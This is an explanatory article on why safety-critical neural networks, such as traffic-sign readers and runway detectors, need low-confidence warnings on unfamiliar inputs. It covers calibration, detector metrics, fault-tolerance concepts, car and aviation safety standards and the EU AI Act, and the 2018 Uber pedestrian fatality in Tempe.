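# Out-of-distribution inputs and the need for low-confidence outputs in safety-critical deep learning

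## What an out-of-distribution input is and what a confidence score measures

A neural network learns its task from examples. To build one that reads traffic signs, engineers collect thousands of photographs, label each with the right sign, and adjust the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. On the road, the network will also receive images of signs, weather and objects unlike anything in those photographs. Researchers call these out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The network still returns an answer for them, and in a vehicle, an aircraft or a clinic, a wrong answer can hurt someone. Safety engineers therefore want an unfamiliar input to trigger a warning, usually a low confidence score, that the rest of the system can act on.

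An Austrian traffic sign is a simple example of an out-of-distribution input for a network trained on German signs. In *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) trained networks on synthetic images of 24 warning and prohibition signs in their German designs, then tested them on the Austrian designs of the same signs. Germany lacks four of the signs, so they made substitutes. Accuracy was 98.85% on the German designs and 82.03% on the Austrian ones, and a few signs caused most of the drop. The networks classified the Austrian sign for trucks with trailers correctly 1.13% of the time, often mistaking it for the plain truck sign.

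A car can be safe without reading every Austrian sign correctly, as long as its sign reader flags the signs it may get wrong. The car can then discard the reading and use a fallback, such as the speed limit stored in its map or a request to the driver. In practice, engineers set a confidence threshold in advance, and any answer below it counts as a low-confidence output. The dangerous outcome is a confident error, a wrong answer above the threshold, because it doesn't trigger the fallback.

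Maletzky and colleagues report only accuracy, not how confident the wrong answers were. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) report confidences in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They built a 41-class sign reader for Indian roads and ran it on a video of places with unfamiliar signs. It labelled two unfamiliar boards "direction" with 50% and 52% confidence, and gave the same label with 89% confidence to a large decorative blue board that wasn't a traffic sign. Their system locks a label once it appears in at least three of the last five readings with an average confidence above 60%. At these confidences, it would lock the wrong label on the decorative board but would not lock the labels on the other two.

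### From logits to confidence

A classifier is a function that takes an input, here a grid of pixel values, and computes one raw score for each class on a fixed list. The raw score is called a logit. The classifier's answer is simply the class with the largest score, which is how Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define it. To turn logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function:

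p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Confidence is the largest of the softmax probabilities. For three classes with logits 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 58.32. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the confidence is about 0.94.

That number measures how far the top logit stands above the others. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 give exactly the same 0.94, because softmax depends only on the differences, even though all three scores are now low. Doubling the original logits to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.997 without changing the order of the classes. (Networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind, tend to widen these gaps as inputs move far away from the training data.)

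The probabilities also have to add up to one across the listed classes, so no probability is left for "none of these". With K classes, the confidence can't fall below 1/K. Adding an "unknown" class only partly fixes this. The Indian system has one and correctly assigned it to one unfamiliar board with 91% confidence, but it still labelled the decorative board "direction".

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

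A distribution assigns a probability to each possible input. An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input doesn't. Nobody can write down the distribution of road photographs, so nobody can tell for certain from a single picture whether it is OOD. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier of small photographs that is 93.7% accurate on the original images. Increasing the brightness by factors of two, three and four lowers its accuracy to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, respectively. Any brightness cut-off between in-distribution and OOD pictures is a choice. Researchers usually follow a convention instead, counting held-out test images as in-distribution and images from a different dataset, or deliberately damaged images, as OOD.

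Out-of-distribution inputs also differ in what has changed. Under covariate shift, the objects are the same but the conditions are new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes this as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Its example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The Austrian truck sign is also a case of covariate shift, since its meaning is the same and only the drawing differs. Semantic shift changes the labels, most often because a new kind of object appears. A classifier can still be right under covariate shift, but it can't correctly label an object whose class isn't on its list, so the only good outcome there is a warning. The Indian test video contains both known signs in unusual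 physical forms and signs from outside the 41 classes. Accuracy on it was 37.05%, compared with 75.33% in dense urban traffic (both figures count signs that the system failed to detect as errors).

Researchers also separate near OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, from far ones, which don't. The decorative blue board was near because it was a blue rectangle with white text, while static from a broken camera would be far. The difference is a matter of degree, and the kind of shift doesn't determine how far an input is from the training data. A picture of a familiar sign in thick fog can look less like the training images than a picture of an unfamiliar sign in clear daylight.

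### Three sets that need not coincide

People often use "OOD" for any input on which a system shouldn't be trusted, which conflates three different sets. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which the system should work, such as daylight, a given region, or a range of approach angles. The training distribution is the source of the training examples. The model's scope, a term from Guérin and colleagues, is the set of inputs on which the model is correct.

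Hodge and colleagues draw the operational design domain (ODD) as a region of the whole world, containing a smaller region that the model covers, with holes where training failed. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, draw a Venn diagram for a system that finds runways in landing images. They place the training distribution inside the ODD and show the model's scope only partly overlapping the ODD. They acknowledge that this nesting is a simplification. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in a public set, about 64%, lay inside their ODD, and they removed the rest before training.

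| Mismatch | Example | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the ODD | A Chinese sign in front of a car built for the European market | Hodge and colleagues |
| Inside the ODD, not covered by the training data | A rare European sign with only a few training images | Hodge and colleagues |
| In the training data, outside the ODD | A landing image from outside the permitted approach cone | Dario and colleagues |
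| In-distribution, model wrong | A sign that the chosen training settings failed to teach | Hodge and colleagues |
| OOD, model right | A photograph of a cat at four times the brightness, still labelled "cat" | Guérin and colleagues |

The last two rows illustrate Guérin and colleagues' main argument, that engineers should judge a warning by whether it catches wrong answers, not by where the input came from. A perfect OOD detector would accept the sign that the model never learned, letting a hazard through, and would reject the bright cat, throwing away a good answer. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) takes the same position and adds that a finished classifier often gets some images in its own training set wrong.

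As a way of scoring warnings this seems right. It is less help in designing them. Dario and colleagues describe the model's scope as purely theoretical, since drawing it would take the true answer for every possible input. Guérin and colleagues reply in effect that on a labelled test set the errors are easy to count. They are, but an engineer who worries about signs that nobody has photographed has no labels for them, and has to fall back on some measure of how unusual the input, or the network's response to it, looks. (The vocabulary isn't settled either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input "out-of-model-scope" when the internal features that the output relies on are missing, which isn't the same as the answer being wrong.)

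### Why calibration on familiar data is not enough

Low confidence can come from ambiguous data. If a distant speed-limit sign is so blurred that "30" and "80" look the same, the right output is about 0.5 for each, and more photographs of the same quality wouldn't improve on it. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when the sign is sharp but no training image showed it. Labelled photographs of that sign would remove the doubt.

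Softmax expresses both kinds of uncertainty in the same number, but ordinary training shapes only one of them. Training reduces a loss, a penalty for putting too little probability on the right label. Blurred signs are in the training set, and a network that gives 0.95 to "30" on them incurs a large loss whenever the label is "80", so it learns to give even scores. Signs missing from the training set never enter the loss, so nothing pushes their logits together, and whether the logits are close or far apart depends on what the network learned about other images. It is therefore unsurprising that one unfamiliar Indian board scored 50% and another 89%.

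Calibrating a classifier on familiar images does not ensure low confidence on out-of-distribution inputs. A classifier is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9 are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of right answers, giving fuller bins more weight. Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides all logits by a single number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.94 to 0.74. Engineers choose T using held-out familiar images.

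Calibration describes averages over one collection of inputs. Suppose a classifier gives confidence 0.9 to 1,000 familiar images and gets 900 right. If it is then shown 100 signs from classes it lacks, it will get all 100 wrong. Whether it gives those signs confidence 0.9 or 0.3, its calibration measured on the familiar images is still perfect. The average can also hide problems on familiar data. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) gives an example of predictions that are calibrated overall but uncalibrated at particular inputs.

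Measurements support this for some models but not all. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests classifiers of satellite images under cloud. In one case with heavy cloud, temperature scaling left the calibration error almost unchanged (0.400 before, 0.403 after) because the scaling had used only clear images. Averaging several models helped somewhat, and using a Gaussian process as the output layer roughly halved the overconfidence. By contrast, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that current image models stay much better calibrated than older ones when photographs are corrupted, and that one family, ConvNeXt, remains underconfident even under severe shift. Good calibration can therefore carry over to new conditions, but not to new classes, where every answer is wrong and a calibrated confidence would have to be zero, which softmax can't produce.

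### Scoring a detector

For a warning, calibration is more than one needs. It is enough that unfamiliar inputs score lower than familiar ones, so that a threshold can separate them. Two scores measure how well a detector does this, and both are easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the detector's score is just the confidence, and an engineer tests it on 20 familiar and 10 unfamiliar images:

| | Confidences |
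| --- | --- |
| Familiar (20) | twelve at 0.99, seven at 0.85, one at 0.45 |
| Unfamiliar (10) | one at 0.95, two at 0.90, seven at 0.50 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly picked familiar image scores higher than a randomly picked unfamiliar one. With 20 familiar and 10 unfamiliar images, there are 200 pairs. The twelve familiar images at 0.99 score higher than all ten unfamiliar images, which gives 120 pairs. The seven at 0.85 score higher than only the seven unfamiliar images at 0.50, which adds 49. The one at 0.45 doesn't score higher than any. The AUROC is therefore 169/200, or 0.845, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

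For the false positive rate at 95% true positives, the engineer first sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, here 19 of 20, which puts it at 0.85. Three of the ten unfamiliar images pass as well, so the rate is 30%. (By this convention "positive" means familiar. Some authors reverse it.)

A detector with an AUROC of 0.845 can still let through three unfamiliar signs in ten while rejecting one familiar sign in twenty. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a car uses only one. This limits what can be concluded from published results such as those in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025), which reports an AUROC above 86% on German traffic signs for a simple detector based on rules about each sign's usual colour and shape. Hodge and colleagues therefore ask for requirements that specify a false positive rate at a given true positive rate.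 Neither measure depends on whether the classifier's answers were right, so a familiar sign that the classifier misreads still counts as a success for the detector if the detector accepts it.

### Where the warning can come from

The simplest way to get a warning is to compare the network's own confidence with a threshold. This takes almost no extra computation, since the network already produces the number, but the confidence is subject to the same flaws as the network. The alternative is a monitor, a component that checks the network's inputs, internal values or outputs while the system runs and can reject the result. For runway detection, Dario and colleagues built one monitor that checks the aircraft's position and angles against the operational design domain (ODD), one that checks simple image properties such as brightness, and one that compares the network's last-layer values with those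 from correct detections. Each monitor misses some problems. For example, a position check can't detect fog in the image, because fog doesn't change the aircraft's position.

A confidence threshold of 60% fails to reject the decorative blue board. Mishra and colleagues suggest also checking how far an input lies from typical training examples, which would use information other than the gap between logits. They haven't tested whether this check would reject the board, and it might not, because the board looks so much like a direction sign.

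## Why fault-tolerant systems need a warning, and what safety standards ask for

Rejecting a reading of a speed limit sign helps a car only if the car can get the limit from another source or drive safely without it. The demand for low-confidence outputs comes from fault-tolerant engineering, which is much older than neural networks. Engineers in this field assume that every part will sometimes fail, and they design the rest of the system to detect the failure and limit its effects.

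### Faults, errors and failures

Much of the vocabulary of fault tolerance comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure happens when a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory, and a fault is the cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant for years until a particular input activates them. Many errors never lead to a failure, for example because the system overwrites the wrong number before using it.

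In the German-trained network that misread the Austrian truck sign, training left a fault in the weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The fault is dormant while the car stays in Germany. At the first Austrian sign, the network's internal values come out wrong (an error), and so does its answer (a failure of the network). For the car, which contains the network, the wrong answer is a fault. It becomes a failure of the car only if the car acts on it, and fault-tolerant design tries to prevent that.

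(Machine learning researchers call any wrong answer an error, and the term "confident error" follows their usage. In the dependability vocabulary it is a failure of the network.)

Avižienis and colleagues call a failure signalled if a mechanism in the system detects it and raises a warning, and unsignalled otherwise. A wrong answer with confidence below the threshold is therefore a signalled failure, and a confident error is an unsignalled one. A correct answer with confidence below the threshold causes a false alarm.

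Object detectors can also fail without a signal. A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds and gives each box a confidence score. If it misses someone, it produces no box, so there is no score to compare with a threshold, and the output looks the same as it would for an empty road. Catching a missed pedestrian takes another check, such as a comparison with radar or with the previous few images.

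### Recovery starts with detection

After detecting an error, a system can recover in several ways. Rollback returns it to a state saved before the error, and rollforward moves it to a new state without the error. A car that rejects a sign reading and keeps the last accepted speed limit is doing something like rollback. If it slows down and relies on its map instead, that is closer to rollforward. Both start only after detection, so neither helps when a wrong output has high confidence and therefore goes undetected.

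Redundancy partly gets around this. An aircraft with three altimeters can always use the middle reading, so one wildly wrong altimeter has no effect, even if nothing detects the fault. Avižienis and colleagues call this masking and point out that it can conceal a gradual loss of redundancy. If one altimeter has failed unnoticed, a second failure can make the middle reading wrong. Practical designs therefore usually combine masking with error detection.

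Dario and colleagues describe run-time monitors for neural networks as fault-tolerance mechanisms and try to match the causes of wrong answers to the older categories of fault. An input from outside the operational design domain (ODD) fits fairly well as an interaction fault, which comes from the system's surroundings. Development faults, such as gaps left by training, are harder to match because an engineer can't easily tell which inputs will activate them. In conventional software, an engineer can at least read the faulty line of code once someone has found it.

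### Where a safe stop exists and where it doesn't

The value of a warning depends on what the system can do in response. Avižienis and colleagues define a system as fail-safe if all its failures are, to an acceptable extent, minor, meaning that the harm is comparable to the benefit of normal service. A slow delivery robot that halts whenever its camera image looks unfamiliar can meet this definition. Someone may have to restart it, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone by standing still.

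A fail-operational system keeps performing its function after a failure. Aerospace specifications often combine this term with "fail-safe". For instance, "FO/FO/FS" means that the system must still work after a first and a second failure and be safe after a third.

A car on a motorway falls between the robot and the aircraft. Stopping in a live lane is dangerous, so the car has to keep steering for perhaps half a minute until it reaches the shoulder. During that time it must still detect the lane, possibly with the same camera whose image triggered the warning.

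A landing aircraft cannot stop safely in mid-air. If a runway-finding network gives a low-confidence output several kilometres out, the crew can go around, which means breaking off the approach, climbing and trying again. This is a good fallback, but it takes height, engine power and time, and there is less of each near the ground. Designers of automatic landing systems have long had to deal with this problem. They call a system fail-passive if, after a failure, it disconnects without upsetting the aircraft's flight path, so that the pilot can take over. A system is fail-operational if, after a failure below a set height, the parts that still work can complete the landing.

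Valentin describes a 2022 report by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on small aircraft that land themselves using a single camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and how uncertain that estimate is. If the camera is the only source of position and uncertainty is high just before touchdown, the fallback is a go-around or a human pilot. With an independent source, such as a radio beam or satellite navigation, the aircraft could finish the landing without the network.

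### A simple controller behind a complex one

The simplex design is a common way to organise a fallback. It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly, and a switch that selects between them. Lui Sha described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples is the Boeing 777, which has an optimised flight controller and a simpler backup based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

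The switch relies on a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. The complex controller can take any action that keeps the system inside that region. The switch hands control to the simple controller before the system leaves the region, because after that the simple controller may no longer be able to keep the system safe.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, and its simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 metres. If the warning and the switch together take half a second, the car covers another 10 metres first, so the handover must begin at least 50 metres before an obstacle. If they take one and a half seconds, it must begin at least 70 metres before. A warning that comes 60 metres before the obstacle therefore prevents a collision in the first case but not the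 second.

In the classic version of this design, the switch monitors measured quantities such as speed, height and pitch angle. It uses them to check whether the aircraft is close to the edge of the recovery region, so it doesn't need a measure of the complex controller's confidence. This doesn't work with a vision network, because the position of the runway or the pedestrian is exactly what the network is supposed to determine. Dario and colleagues argue more generally that safety monitors work well when a system can measure its own state and that of its surroundings, possibly through redundant sensors, but that complex vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative to the network. The switch then has to rely on signs of trouble in the image or in the network itself, and confidence is the easiest of these to obtain.

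### What makes a warning predictable

The people who design the braking system need to know the warning's threshold, delay and meaning before the network is used on the road.

Engineers have to choose and test the confidence threshold again for each version of the network they put in the car. Suppose they choose 0.85 because 95% of familiar signs score at least that much. They then retrain the network with more photographs, and all its confidences rise slightly. Accuracy may have improved, but a threshold of 0.85 now rejects fewer inputs than before, including fewer inputs that the network misclassifies.

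A warning's delay runs from the arrival of the unfamiliar image to the start of the fallback. Many systems wait for several low-confidence images in a row to avoid reacting to a single bad one. At 10 images a second, waiting for three adds 0.2 seconds after the first, or 4 metres in the braking example. Averaging the answers of several networks can add more delay, because each image takes more computation. A warning that usually takes 0.2 seconds but occasionally takes two seconds is hard to design around, because the fallback must allow for the slow case.

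The meaning of a low-confidence warning is harder to specify than its threshold or delay, because a low score doesn't show whether a sign is blurred or unfamiliar. The car can wait until it is closer to a blurred sign, but with an unfamiliar one, waiting may raise confidence in the same wrong answer. The simplest solution is one fallback that is safe in both cases, though this makes the car more cautious than necessary with blurred signs.

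### How rare confident errors would have to be

The following example uses invented numbers. A vehicle meets an unfamiliar object or scene once every 1,000 hours of operation, on average. Its designers want unfamiliar inputs to cause no more than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, or one in ten million hours. If every confident error on an unfamiliar input is dangerous, and p is the share of unfamiliar inputs that produce one, then

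10⁻³ per hour × p ≤ 10⁻⁷ per hour, so p ≤ 10⁻⁴.

At most 1 unfamiliar input in 10,000 may lead to a confident error. Demonstrating this by testing alone, at 95% statistical confidence, would take about 30,000 independent unfamiliar inputs with no confident errors. In dependability terms, the warning needs 99.99% coverage, where coverage is the probability that a safety mechanism works, given that the fault or error has occurred. A detector that accepts three unfamiliar signs in ten, like the one in the earlier scoring example, would exceed the limit by a factor of 3,000 if all three answers were wrong and dangerous.

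The limit on confident errors depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. If only 1 in 100 confident errors leads to danger, perhaps because the road is usually empty or the map contradicts the wrong sign, the network may make confident errors on 1 in 100 unfamiliar inputs. The designers then have to show that so few confident errors lead to danger. If, instead, unfamiliar inputs come every 10 hours rather than every 1,000, the limit falls to 1 in a million. Nobody knows the rate of unfamiliar inputs exactly before deployment, and it changes in a new country or in winter. Avižienis and colleagues treat the accuracy of such assumptions as a separate kind of coverage, which depends on whether the faults that occur in operation are the ones the designers assumed.

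Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more confident errors, but it would also cause many false alarms, because most inputs are familiar. A camera that takes 10 images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If the monitor rejects 1% of familiar images, it raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. A driver would soon ignore them, and a car that braked each time would be dangerous.

Requiring three rejected images in a row should help. If false alarms on successive images were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the car would have about 0.036 false alarms an hour, or one every 28 hours. But successive images are nearly identical. If false alarms come in runs of ten, because an odd shadow stays in view for a second, the 360 rejected images an hour form 36 runs, each long enough to trigger an alarm. The true figure will lie between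 these extremes, and engineers have to measure it on continuous video, because shuffled photographs don't preserve the runs.

Avižienis and colleagues list the conflict between safety and availability among the trade-offs designers must make. The conflict is more severe in a fail-operational system, because each false alarm uses up a backup or forces a go-around.

### Why a second network helps less than it seems

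One response is to add a second network and reject any input on which the two disagree. Suppose each network makes a confident error on 1 unfamiliar input in 100. If their errors were independent, both would be confidently wrong on 1 unfamiliar input in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100), which is the target.

Now suppose that 2% of unfamiliar inputs are hard. On a hard input, each network has a 50% chance of a confident error, and on the other 98% it never makes one. Each network still has an overall rate of 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 in 100. But both are wrong on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 of unfamiliar inputs, or 1 in 200. That is 50 times the target. (This assumes that the two give the same wrong answer. If one reads "30" and the other "80", the comparison catches them.)

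Neither network influences the other in this example. For any one input their errors are independent, and the problem comes entirely from the fact that the same inputs are hard for both. In general, if θ(x) is the chance that a network built in this way makes a confident error on input x, the average chance that two such networks both do so is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over unfamiliar inputs and Var is the variance. The first term is the result under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. In the example the first is 0.0001 and the second 0.0049.

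Eckhardt and Lee made this argument about ordinary software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Knight and Leveson supported it with an experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 programmers work separately from the same specification and ran the programs on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

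A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several parts fail. According to Avižienis and colleagues, identical copies are enough to protect against worn-out hardware, because two chips rarely break at the same moment. Copies don't help with what they call solid development faults, which produce the same error whenever the same input recurs. A trained network with fixed weights normally behaves like this, so a second copy would repeat every mistake. The usual remedy is to use separate designs, and a network with a different structure is a separate design in some sense. But if both networks learned from the same photographs, neither has seen the unfamiliar sign, and both may have learned that blue rectangles with white text are direction signs.

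A radar, a map or a position from satellite navigation adds more because it gets its information in another way, but the causes of failure can still overlap. Heavy rain degrades a camera and can also affect a laser scanner, and a new road layout is missing from both the photographs and the map. Designers can't multiply the failure rates of two sensors unless they have looked for shared causes.

### The status of the standards and laws

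Several standards and laws apply to such systems. Most require engineers to find and control hazards but leave the method open. None prescribes a confidence threshold for neural networks. Their legal force and their status as of October 2026 vary considerably.

| Document | Status | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | In force since August 2024, but the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding law once the duties start |
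| ISO 26262 (cars, malfunctions) | Second edition, 2018 | Voluntary standard, often a condition of supply contracts |
| ISO 21448 (cars, limits of the function) | First edition, 2022 | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars, AI) | Published in December 2024 | Voluntary and provisional specification |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (AI in all industries) | Published in January 2024, with TS 22440 as the successor project | Technical report without requirements |
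| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Guidance, which EASA can invoke in a certification project |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026, comments closed in August | Draft guidance |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Published in November 2025 | Proposed rules |

### What the car standards require

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, and it turns the detection-and-recovery scheme into explicit requirements. Developers assign each hazard an integrity level from A to D, according to how severe it is, how often the car is exposed to it and how well a driver could control it. They derive safety goals from the hazards, and for these goals they specify a safe state or a way to keep operating in a reduced mode. The car must detect a fault and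 react within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long the fault can last before it leads to a hazardous event. The standard also requires an analysis of common-cause failures wherever a design relies on two parts being independent.

The target failure rates in ISO 26262 don't apply to a neural network's errors, however. The usual target at level D, fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, covers random hardware failures such as a broken memory cell. For mistakes in design and software, the standard prescribes development methods instead. Avižienis and colleagues give a reason that still largely holds. When they wrote, there was no accepted way to calculate a meaningful probability for safety against accidental development faults, so assessors looked at how carefully developers had worked. A network that hasn't learned to recognize a rare sign has this kind of fault. The limit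 of 10⁻⁷ in the invented example is therefore a design target that an engineer might choose, not a requirement of ISO 26262.

ISO 26262 is also difficult to apply because a network that misreads an unfamiliar sign hasn't malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. Every chip works, and the software computes exactly what it should from the weights. ISO 21448 fills this gap by covering the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that remain even when everything works as designed. Developers must look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a limitation of the system into hazardous behaviour. They classify scenarios as hazardous or not and as known or unknown, then try to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable.

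An unfamiliar sign that the network misreads fits the definition of a triggering condition well. ISO 21448 therefore comes close to covering out-of-distribution inputs, and it explicitly addresses unknown hazardous scenarios. The requirement for low confidence on out-of-distribution inputs is an inference from the standard. A developer could also reduce the risk by using a map, restricting the car to certain roads, or making the car's behaviour depend less on the function.

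ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the approach of both standards to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses when an industry needs a document before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It covers the data, the development process, monitoring in operation, and architectural measures such as redundancy around the AI component. The developer has to use all of these to argue that the component is safe enough. Hodge and colleagues call this argument a safety case, a structured chain of claims with evidence for each. They describe how engineers derive safety requirements for a single network from the hazards of the whole vehicle, and how the case must stay valid during operation. The claims no longer hold if the car leaves the conditions that the case assumes, so they want a monitor to detect this and a plan for responding to each alert.

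ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers more than cars. It groups AI technology by how far existing safety standards can cover it. Its suggestions include mechanisms that detect when to switch away from the AI component and supervisors that keep its outputs within safe limits, which amounts to the simplex design. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. The two organisations have drafted a successor, TS 22440, with requirements that developers could claim to meet.

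### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to maintain it throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or in its environment. Developers can choose how to achieve robustness, and one option is redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Recital 75, part of the Act's introductory text, comes closer to describing a monitor. It describes a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it meets certain anomalies or operates outside predetermined boundaries. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties.

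An engineer can reasonably read Article 15 as requiring a system to handle unfamiliar inputs, since these are a clear example of an inconsistency between the system and its environment, but reading it as requiring low softmax confidence on them would go too far.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies Article 15 directly to many AI systems in medical devices but leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws. Lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they update those laws. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

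### What aviation guidance adds

Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific than the AI Act about unfamiliar inputs. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, summarise aviation certification guidance as requiring supervision of environmental conditions during operation and a check that these conditions match the training distribution. The first requirement calls for an ODD monitor, and the second comes close to requiring an out-of-distribution detector. Dario and colleagues also cite EASA as stressing the need for out-of-distribution monitoring.

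No general rule yet makes EASA's objectives mandatory for everyone, but a company seeking approval for a runway-finding network may have to meet them in practice. In the foreword to Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA calls them a first set of usable objectives and says explicitly that they are not definitive or detailed guidance. Manufacturers can use the paper to prepare for approval, and EASA can refer to it in an individual certification project, for example through a document called a Certification Review Item.

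The idea of monitoring both inputs and uncertainty came up early in this work. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a 2021 report written with the company Daedalean, includes out-of-distribution inputs and the estimation and validation of uncertainty in the safety assessment. It also discusses combining a network with classical filtering and tracking, which can use the aircraft's earlier positions to detect an implausible new one.

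In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA presents the notice as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains Article 15. If EASA adopts the specifications, they would apply the Act's general duty of robustness to aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the notice as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. The task is broad, and EASA's terms of reference for it list existing regulations on pilots, air traffic controllers, air traffic management, drone airspace and aerodromes. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed the notice as a proposal.

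That paper also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, including whether the validation evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, how the applicant will detect data drift after deployment, and whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and that operators may trust a system too much or too little. Operators who received 360 false alarms an hour would probably trust the system too little.

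Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper covers new Level 3 applications, which EASA (2026) describes as advanced automation with the human end user either at a remote location or not present during the operation. An aircraft with this level of automation might have no pilot to take over on final approach, and it could not stop in mid-air. A low-confidence output from its runway detector would have to trigger an automatic go-around or switch the landing to another source of position data, and the designers would have to show that either could begin in time.

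## What deployed systems have done with unfamiliar inputs

Most public evidence about how systems in vehicles and clinics handle unfamiliar inputs comes from accident investigations, recall notices and disputes with regulators. These sources describe the events from the input to the harm, which laboratory tests can't do. But they rarely include confidence scores or describe the training data, so readers usually have to infer that an input was out-of-distribution from how odd it looks to them.

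### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at just over 70 km/h, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the car's recordings, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software labelled the woman and where it expected her to go.

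| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
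| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software had a label for pedestrians but never applied it to her. The label "other", which meant an unknown object, is the closest thing in these recordings to a low-confidence output, but it didn't make the car more cautious. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting its movement, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking towards the car's lane.

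The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about violent braking for nonexistent hazards. The operator got no alert during that second. Uber relied on her to notice hazards, but she had been looking down towards her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. When the delay ended, braking within the software's limits couldn't prevent the collision. For such cases Uber had programmed the software to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually instead of braking fully. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car.

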